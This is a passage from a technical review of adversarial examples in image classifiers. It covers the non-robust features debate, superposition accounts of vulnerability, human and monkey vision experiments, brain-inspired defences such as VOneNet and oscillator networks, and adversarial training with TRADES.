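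The outcome reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the shifted-label set by attacking a robust network. The network trained on this set mostly gave the next class, as a person taught from the same pictures would. It gave the next class for 65.5% of test images and the true class for 5.8%.

The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Five architectures were trained on the shifted-label set. Normally trained versions of the architectures that learned more from it were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50. If two networks learn the same fragile features from the same data, an attack that reverses those features will work on both.

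### Objections and rival explanations

The online journal *Distill* published six replies in August 2019. Two of them tested whether the wrong-label result really comes from non-robust features.

Visible features might have leaked into the labels. In the random-label set, a visible feature starts out unrelated to the new label, but the attack can shift it very slightly towards that label in every picture, and a network might learn from these small changes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten linear features whose robustness can be calculated from a formula. A linear classifier restricted to these features and trained on the random-label set reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the full network's advantage over guessing. Goh regards this as a weak lower bound on the effect. With the shifted-label set, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse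 than guessing. The shifted-label result is therefore more reliable, despite the full network's lower accuracy.

The shifted-label experiment also answers a point about definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, observed that a feature can count as useful and non-robust when it is only the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless part. If the features were all of this kind, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the shifted-label set would learn the wrong classes from the useful part. The network mostly learned the right classes.

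Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no features of this kind. The method uses the target network and ten others trained on the same data from different random starts. At each step, the attack changes the pixels so that the target network favours the wrong class while the other ten still favour the right one. The attack therefore cannot use patterns that all the networks have learned and must rely on quirks of the target.

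At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples on the fresh network. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with the new examples, the resulting network scored 2.5% on the true classes and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned to match the visible content of the images to the shifted labels, as a person would have.

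Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile direction. Every image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A neural network was also robust after one pass through the data. But after it had been trained to fit nearly all of 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. The experiment is a small example of the conflict between fitting noisy labels and smoothness, which Bubeck and Sellke later formalized in a theorem.

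In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both constructions. They wrote that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a network's accidental faults would leave the useful but fragile features in place. They also noted that networks learned nothing from examples that do not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts.

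Their further argument, that networks prefer non-robust features when the two kinds conflict, is weaker. In Nakkiran's own run with ordinary PGD and ℓ∞ changes, the network predicted the shifted class 40.4% of the time and the true class 23.7%. The preference evidently depends on the attack method.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the wrong-label result without assuming any useful fragile features. In its model, all natural images lie on a thin sheet, and training places the class boundary very close to the sheet, a distance ε below each cat image and ε above each guacamole image. An attack pushes a cat image down by 2ε, to a point ε beyond the boundary, and relabels it "guacamole". It pushes a guacamole image up by 2ε and relabels it "cat". If a new network trained on these images again places its boundary ε away from them, it puts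 the boundary above the images now labeled "guacamole" and below those now labeled "cat", which almost reproduces the old boundary. Clean cat images are still above it, so the new network classifies them correctly.

The wrong-label experiment alone is not enough to decide between these explanations. But under both, the small changes contain information about the location of the first network's decision boundary.

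### Are non-robust features useful for anything else?

A pattern can predict an image's label without describing the image well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, therefore asked whether non-robust features help in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. They tested three such methods, which train a network to fill in hidden patches, to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same, or to remove noise. After each, they trained a linear classifier on what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached from the original images.

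On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features did well in supervised training but fell to 31% under the worst method. These features came from a supervised classifier, which may partly explain the drop, but features that Li and colleagues took from self-supervised networks did not carry over to other methods either. Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

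Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute it, because their definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label. A supervised classifier is no harder to attack if its non-robust features would be useless for filling in missing image patches.

The same study retested the filtered training set with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on such a set kept 18.93% accuracy, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, one supervised network kept 12.37%. Self-supervised networks trained on filtered images did worse, and one kept only 0.23%. Filtering the data gives some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does, and the amount depends on the training method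 and the norm.

### Texture and fine detail

Non-robust features look like noise to people, so texture and fine detail are obvious candidates. Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Ilyas and colleagues report that Geirhos's group made a version of ImageNet without texture information and found that it improved performance on certain corruptions. This is evidence about which cues networks use, but tolerance of corruptions is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

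Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. Grain and sharp edges have high frequencies, and a clear sky has low ones. Engstrom and colleagues discuss another of the *Distill* replies, which showed that networks can learn to classify images from the high-frequency part alone, even though that part means little to people. Adversarial changes also often look like high-frequency noise.

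Blurring every image would not make a network safe from attack. Blurring removes high-frequency patterns, but a pattern's fragility depends on how small a change can reverse it. Nakkiran gives a plausible example in which an attack that makes a network mistake a dog for an aeroplane may tint the picture blue, because aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky. A faint tint over the whole picture has a low frequency, so blurring does not remove it.

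Blurring protects against random noise much better than against an attack. Suppose a filter replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average. This shrinks independent noise in the 16 pixels to a quarter of its size, but if an attacker raises all 16 pixels by eight levels, the average also rises by eight. A CIFAR-10 image has 192 such block values across its three colours, and the attacker can choose the direction of each. By the same √d estimate as for single pixels, the best choice moves a linear score about 14 times as far as random shifts of the blocks would. Blurring therefore lowers the ratio from about 55 to 14 without removing the attack, and it discards high-frequency detail that helped with clean images. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises reliance on any pattern that the attack can reverse, whatever its frequency.

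### Features that share dimensions

The experiments above concern patterns in images, while other researchers have looked for the weakness in how a network stores the features it learns. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need many more features than that. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some of the features' directions to overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and proposed that it causes adversarial examples.

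Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. Point them 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their strengths. The network reads a feature by projecting the stored vector onto that feature's direction. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so the reading of the third feature is

a₃ − ½a₁ − ½a₂

Lowering a₁ and a₂ by 0.2 each causes interference, an unwanted contribution that raises the reading of the third feature by 0.2 even though a₃ has not changed.

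If all three features have equal strength, the stored vectors cancel and the readings are all zero. The scheme works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active in any one image. Networks can also suppress small interference with a threshold that readings must exceed. An attacker gets past the threshold by activating features in combinations that natural images rarely contain. The old argument that many small changes add up also applies inside the network. If a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, shifting each of those by 0.02 in the right direction moves the first feature's reading by 0.2.

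*Toy Models of Superposition* found that toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

### Interventions on superposition and on robustness

A correlation between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in a toy network doesn't show which causes the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested both directions by changing superposition and measuring robustness, then changing robustness and measuring superposition. Their network compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. The attacker tries to make the reconstruction as bad as possible by changing the input by up to a tenth of the average input vector's length.

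Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by changing how often each feature was active, from always to one time in ten, and trained 30 networks across that range. Rarer features led to more superposition, and more superposition led to greater vulnerability. However, vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. A weakness of the design is that changing how often features are active also changes the test data, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with rarer features look safer.

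To vary robustness, Gorton and Lewis trained the same kind of network on half clean and half attacked inputs. These hardened networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair that they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the hardened one. Hardened networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

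Nobody has a method for setting the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18, so for a real vision network Gorton and Lewis could only vary robustness and measure superposition. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. It rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks with less error, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images, whereas FGSM images activated hardly any more than clean ones.

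Reconstruction error is an indirect measure, because robust networks might simply have less varied activations, which are easier for any autoencoder to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also gives a reason for caution about autoencoders themselves. It reports that autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

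A different measure gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also fitted sparse autoencoders, but they counted effective features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the count is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 when four features are equally active and near 1 when one of the four accounts for nearly all the activity. F divided by the number of neurons measures superposition.

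Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can lower or raise the number of features a network represents. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, the number should always fall. In small networks, it fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but rose to as much as double on two-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features while late layers gained up to four times as many. The late gains disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it has to prune features.

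The two ResNet-18 results may be compatible, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and so leaves the network less spare capacity. A network could also hold more features yet arrange them so that they interfere less. But the result of Bereska and colleagues rules out the prediction that a more robust network always has less superposition.

### Predicting an attack from the geometry

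Features inside a network are hard to identify, except in the final layer, where each class has a known direction. A standard ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 dimensions, so those directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used this fact to predict what an attack should look like.

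They began with an artificial task. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence, so it can be recomputed after an attack. A linear network compresses the input with a matrix Wₑ into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then reads class c along a direction w_c. The best ℓ2 attack for raising class k above class j is then

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

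This changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_k − w_j, including classes not involved in the attack. PGD does not use the formula, but the changes it found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

Transfer also depended on the geometry of how networks arranged their classes. When the input features were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations among the input features made every network learn nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

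Stevinson and colleagues next tested vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared how the pixel change altered the class scores with the changes predicted from the final layer's geometry, leaving out the original and target classes because those would have matched automatically. In one case, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

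The strong result comes from a network with a very narrow layer, whose clean accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 89.3% when the layer had ten dimensions. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Networks without a narrow layer can also show the effect if training makes them use few of their dimensions. With a stronger penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, because attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

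### Whether the two accounts are rivals

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the accounts in a toy network like that of Gorton and Lewis. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and labelled them robust, then multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labelled them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, which leaves the network with less to store.

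The exact match is less impressive than it sounds because "non-robust" here means faint. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a faint feature can take. Any attack can overwhelm such a feature, and ignoring it barely hurts the network's performance. The task is also reconstruction, which involves no labels, so these features do not meet the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, who require a non-robust feature to predict a label. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on images.

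The accounts are mostly compatible because Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns in the data a network learns to use, while the superposition studies describe how it stores them. To explain the wrong-label experiment, Gorton and Lewis propose that the added changes encode interfering combinations of useful features.

Neither account explains the other's results, however. The classifier in the model of Tsipras and colleagues computes a single score without compressing features into too few dimensions, but it is still vulnerable because the data contain fragile features. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input value is reliable evidence, and vulnerability appears only with compression. In Nakkiran's task with black and white images, a network that has fitted wrong labels is vulnerable without compression or fragile features. Adversarial examples can therefore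 arise in at least three ways, and all three may occur in a trained vision system.

Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature's robustness depends on the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues disagree, holding that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one that does not. If they are right, storing features in a better arrangement could make a network more robust without giving up any of them. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most of the fragile features in photographs, a network has to stop using those features to become robust, and will usually lose some accuracy.

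The evidence for fragile features in the data is currently stronger because it comes from interventions on real images with real classifiers, whereas the best causal evidence for superposition comes from toy networks and classifiers with an artificially narrow layer. Researchers could settle the matter if they found a way to reduce superposition in an ordinary vision network without changing its training images or using attacks in training, and then measured its robust accuracy.

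## Comparisons with human and animal vision

People recognise objects in photographs despite pixel changes that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. This is the main reason to think that a vision system can be both accurate and robust, and it has led researchers to copy parts of the visual system into networks. But the comparison is uneven, because an attacker can compute gradients for a network but not for a brain. Experimenters usually test people on images made to fool networks. These are transfer attacks, which can make a vulnerable system look safe, as one did with Mądry and colleagues' hardened network. Human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, sometimes used as a ceiling for adversarial training, has the same limitation.

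### Perturbations made for networks, shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make the transfer as strong as possible. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, some with an added layer that imitates how the eye blurs images away from the centre of gaze. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

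A visible perturbation could cause errors just by degrading the image. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to its image. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the original attacks fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the original than with the flipped version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and gives the increase in the error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points.

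In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback connections in the visual cortex, which need time to act, may correct the error. Alternatively, people with time to look may be just as vulnerable, but to different images, because the attacked networks have no feedback connections.

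Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit, used changes of 2 to 16 levels, and showed two altered copies of one picture side by side. In the most informative version, they perturbed one copy of a picture, such as one of an omelette, towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to pick the more cat-like copy in some trials and the more truck-like copy in others. The same pair produced different answers to the two questions, so people were not just picking the clearer copy.

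Across 389 participants and all sizes of change, people chose the copy that the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only two levels, people chose it on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. People made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed, even at 16 levels. The perturbations therefore slightly biased people's forced choices but rarely stopped them from recognising the object.

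The adversarial changes pushed people towards the intended class, which should not happen if such changes were only quirks of particular networks. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that the changes carry real information about the class. But the experiment used attacks on several networks at once, which favour patterns the networks share, so it does not show that a typical attack on one network would affect people.

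Forced-choice experiments need careful controls. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, which were easier because the list of possible answers was short. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' question about two copies of the same picture is harder to answer by such guesswork.

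### Recordings from monkey visual cortex

Recording from neurons allows a more direct attack on a brain. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to alter images. The altered images shifted the choices of monkeys and people in the predicted direction, but the changes were plainly visible, with ℓ2 lengths of 21 to 43.

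Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* *neural representations*, used much smaller changes. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. Their procedure ran for six days:

1. Fit a network that predicts each site's response to an image. The starting point was a ResNet-50 that had already had adversarial training.
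2. Run PGD on the fitted network to find the change that should move a site's response the most.
3. Show the monkey the clean and altered images for a tenth of a second each and count the spikes.
4. Refit the network to the new recordings and repeat the next day.

By the sixth day, the smallest changes were moving the neurons' responses 2.7 times as far as on the second. To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided the largest response change they could find by the site's ordinary variation across clean images:

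sensitivity = average of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here r is the response and σ is its standard deviation over many clean images. By this measure, the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two adversarially trained networks. The attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect model of its neurons, so their true sensitivity can only be higher.

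The neurons responded to changes of ℓ2 length 1, which is less than turning one pixel from black to white. People comparing clean images with images altered by that amount were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A change of length roughly 2.5 to 4 was enough to make a site respond to its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred. At length 10, the average response reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

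The finding weakens the case for copying the brain's individual features, although it comes from one animal and few sites. Guo and colleagues measured neurons rather than decisions, so it does not show that monkeys misidentify the altered images. They suggest that the brain may correct errors by combining many neurons or in a later area, or that primate recognition may be less robust than everyone assumes. An attack on the animal's choices, refined daily in the same way, could help distinguish these possibilities.

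### Images on which robust networks disagree

A network could resist small changes to an image as well as a person does and still categorize images differently than people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues looked for such differences in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) by creating images that two robust networks classify differently.

They used four ImageNet networks with adversarial training: the convolutional ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L. Their accuracy under AutoAttack, at the standard budget of 4/255, ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks f and g and each pair of classes A and B, a search looked for an image x that minimised

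−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This quantity is small only when f labels the image A and g labels it B, both with high confidence. The search adjusted 130 numbers fed into BigGAN, an image-generating network, rather than individual pixels, so that the results would contain object-like forms instead of static. It needed no gradients from the classifiers, so gradient masking could not affect it.

Eight classes, including lion, tailed frog, race car and container ship, gave 56 ordered pairs. The experiment used three images for each combination of a class pair with one of six network pairs, or 1,008 images in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images with no time limit, choosing between the two networks' answers and reporting how sure they were. Ten people judged each image.

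On images designed to make two networks disagree, the networks matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw the image matched the individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Ambiguous images do not explain the difference, because the networks agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time on images that all ten people classified the same way, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when people said they were certain.

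This result is partly due to how the images were chosen. The two networks being compared always give opposite answers, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. Average agreement across all four networks on these images therefore has to be 50%, however good the networks are. No network did much better than the others, which is informative because the choice of images did not guarantee it. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose preferences matched those of the average person scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images designed to make it disagree with another network, well above any of the real networks.

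Networks that were not used to make an image give a fairer estimate of agreement with people. When each of the four networks was tested on images made with the other three, its agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make or select any of the images. Their average agreement with an individual person was 67.3%, whereas two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The design did not force these networks towards 50% agreement, so the 14-point gap is a real difference on these images.

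The gap on these images is probably larger than on ordinary photographs. The search kept only images where, whatever label a person gives, at least one robust ImageNet network disagrees, and networks trained on the same data tend to share errors. Nobody searched for images that people would label differently from each other.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and agreement with people among the 17 networks, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%. They tested no ordinary networks, so adversarial training may still make a difference. They cite earlier work on small images by Golan and colleagues, in which people tended to side with a robust network when it disagreed with a non-robust one. They also cite several studies in which images optimised on robust networks changed human perception or the activity of monkey neurons.

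The results are compatible because adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer stable within a small distance of its training photographs. The generated images can lie far from any photograph, where training provides little information about which class is right. An attacker who can submit any picture, as in content moderation, could use such images even against a network with a high robustness score, because the score only measures stability near photographs.

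### Putting a simulated visual cortex in front of a network

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, started from a correlation. Across 30 ImageNet networks, those that better predicted recordings from monkeys' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, were also more accurate under weak attacks (r = 0.85). The correlation was still 0.73 without the three networks that had had adversarial training. They then built VOneNet, which replaces a network's first layers with a fixed simulation of this area:

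- Filters respond to stripes of a particular orientation, width and position. Dapello and colleagues drew these settings from measurements of real neurons and did not train them.
- Half of the units act like "simple" cells, which keep only positive filter responses. The others act like "complex" cells, which respond to a stripe pattern whatever its exact alignment.
- Each unit adds random noise with a variance equal to its activity, as neurons roughly do.

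An ordinary trainable network follows. The noise makes each gradient slightly different, so an attacker who relies on a single gradient may move the pixels in a poor direction. Dapello and colleagues therefore adapted PGD to average ten gradients at every step, each backpropagated through the whole model. They also checked that larger perturbation budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero.

The attack suited the defence, but the main ℓ∞ tests allowed changes of only 1/1020 and 1/255, a sixteenth and a quarter of the standard ImageNet budget. VOneNet was much more accurate than ordinary networks in these tests. Averaged over attacks and common corruptions, it beat the best rival by 3.3 points, but adversarial training did better on the attacks alone. NeurIPS accepted the work, although its reviewers had concerns about the strength of the robustness tests.

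Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the same front end, followed by a small three-layer network, at the full CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They also replaced the simulated cortex with a wavelet transform, a standard set of mathematical filters at several scales that is not based on recordings from monkeys.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
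|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated visual cortex with neural noise | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| Wavelets with uniform noise (standard deviation 0.2) | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row is the best basis for comparison. That figure is 9.47% for the simulated cortex, about the level of guessing, and 26.18% for adversarial training. The simulated cortex looks slightly better than adversarial training when judged by AutoAttack alone, but AutoAttack was much less effective than plain PGD against every noisy network. A standard attack such as AutoAttack may therefore overstate the robustness of a model that behaves randomly.

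The wavelet results suggest that the protection comes mainly from noise, combined with suitable filters, rather than from close imitation of the monkey cortex. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) offers an explanation for the effect of noise. With noise, repeated presentations of one image produce a cloud of internal responses instead of a single point. A small attack moves the cloud by less than its width, so the clean and attacked clouds overlap and later layers can treat them alike. The same spreading makes different classes harder to tell apart, which lowers accuracy on clean images. In Su and Kempe's tests, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.35 lowered the wavelet network's clean accuracy from 56.27% to 36.02%.

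Copying the eye has had similarly limited success. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gave some networks a retina-like input, sharp at the centre and coarse towards the edges, and in other models filtered the image at several scales. It tested them with PGD attacks, which in one experiment averaged gradients over five random versions of the transformation. Both mechanisms helped against small perturbations but not against large ones. A related defence, ensembles that view an image at several resolutions, is among those that attackers have since studied individually.

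### Oscillating units and predictive training

The most striking recent claim for a brain-inspired design comes from Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their September 2026 model replaces ordinary units with oscillators that influence one another, loosely like groups of neurons that fire in rhythm. Each oscillator is an arrow of length 1. In the main model the arrows have two dimensions, so each one resembles the hand of a clock. At every step, arrow xᵢ moves according to

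xᵢ ← normalise(xᵢ + γ[Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(yᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)])

Ωᵢ makes the arrow rotate by itself, yᵢ is the influence of the image, and the weights Jᵢⱼ set how strongly neighbouring arrows pull on it. Proj keeps only the part of the pull that turns the arrow, γ is the step size, and normalising restores the arrow's length to 1. The hope is that neighbours will pull back arrows that an attack disturbs.

Habibi and colleagues first train the network without labels to predict its representation of one altered view of an image from another such view. They then train it to classify in the ordinary way, without adversarial images. They estimate that training takes about 358 times less computation than it does for a leading adversarially trained model.

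On CIFAR-10, the model had an accuracy of 86.81% on clean images and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for random models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. This version uses two variants of PGD and averages 20 gradients per step to account for the arrows' random starting positions. Habibi and colleagues report no attack designed for the oscillators themselves.

A transfer test by Habibi and colleagues indicates that their white-box attack was too weak. The oscillator model's accuracy fell to 70.59% on images made by running PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50. This transfer attack did more damage than the white-box attack, even though it never used the oscillator model's gradients. The model's robust accuracy therefore cannot be above 70.59%, which is below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024 with adversarial training. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive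 attacks may lower it further.

The same test casts doubt on the benefit of the predictive training. Without that training, the oscillator network scored 64.98% under the white-box attack and 67.05% under the transferred one, consistent with white-box attacks normally being stronger. Adding the training raised the white-box score by 11.65 points but the transfer score by only 3.54. Much of the apparent gain could come from gradients becoming less useful to the attacker.

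Robustness also vanished when the arrows had four dimensions instead of two. Clean accuracy rose to 92.06%, and accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows constrain one another more tightly, which limits how much an attack can change them. Gradient masking in the two-dimensional model would produce the same pattern. A simple check would be to test the two-dimensional model on images made by attacking the four-dimensional one, whose gradients clearly work for attacks.

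## Adversarial training and standard attack tests

Adversarial training has produced the highest robust accuracies that have so far held up under strong attack. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets represents an attacker who finds, for each training image x, the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The designer chooses weights θ to minimize the average of those worst losses, which is the minimum outside the brackets. With ε set to zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

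In practice, PGD stands in for the exact maximum. One step of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of PGD on the pixels, usually seven to ten.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Throw the attacked images away and start again with the next batch.

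Training needs new attacks as the weights are updated, because the worst change for the old weights may no longer fool the network. If the PGD search misses the worst change, the network learns to resist only the changes that PGD finds.

### TRADES and the cost of a training step

Mądry and colleagues' loss uses only attacked images. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative called TRADES, which most leading models now use:

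L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right-hand term compares the network's class probabilities for the clean and attacked images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. This term does not use the label y, so it rewards a stable answer whether or not the answer is right. The number β sets the weight given to stability.

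A two-class network might give the right class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. Its clean loss would be 0.11, and the divergence between its two predictions would be 0.23. With β = 5, a common setting, the total TRADES loss would be about 1.24. A network that gave 0.7 to both images would have a total loss of only 0.36. TRADES therefore favours the less confident but steadier network, which suggests one reason clean accuracy falls.

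Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the cost in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary training step costs about three: one forward pass, and a backward pass for the weights that takes as much work as two. With TRADES and ten steps of PGD the bill is:

- 20 for the PGD steps, at one forward pass and one pixel gradient each
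- 1 for the clean probabilities that PGD needs
- 2 to compute the loss on the clean and the attacked image
- 4 for the backward pass through both

That makes 27, or nine times the ordinary amount. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that one large CIFAR-10 network took more than 16 days to train this way on a machine with four V100 graphics processors.

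### Overfitting to the training attacks

Hardened networks typically resist attack far more often on their training images than on test images. Schmidt and colleagues' network, for example, resisted attack on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. Longer training can reduce robust accuracy on test images, which often peaks partway through and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

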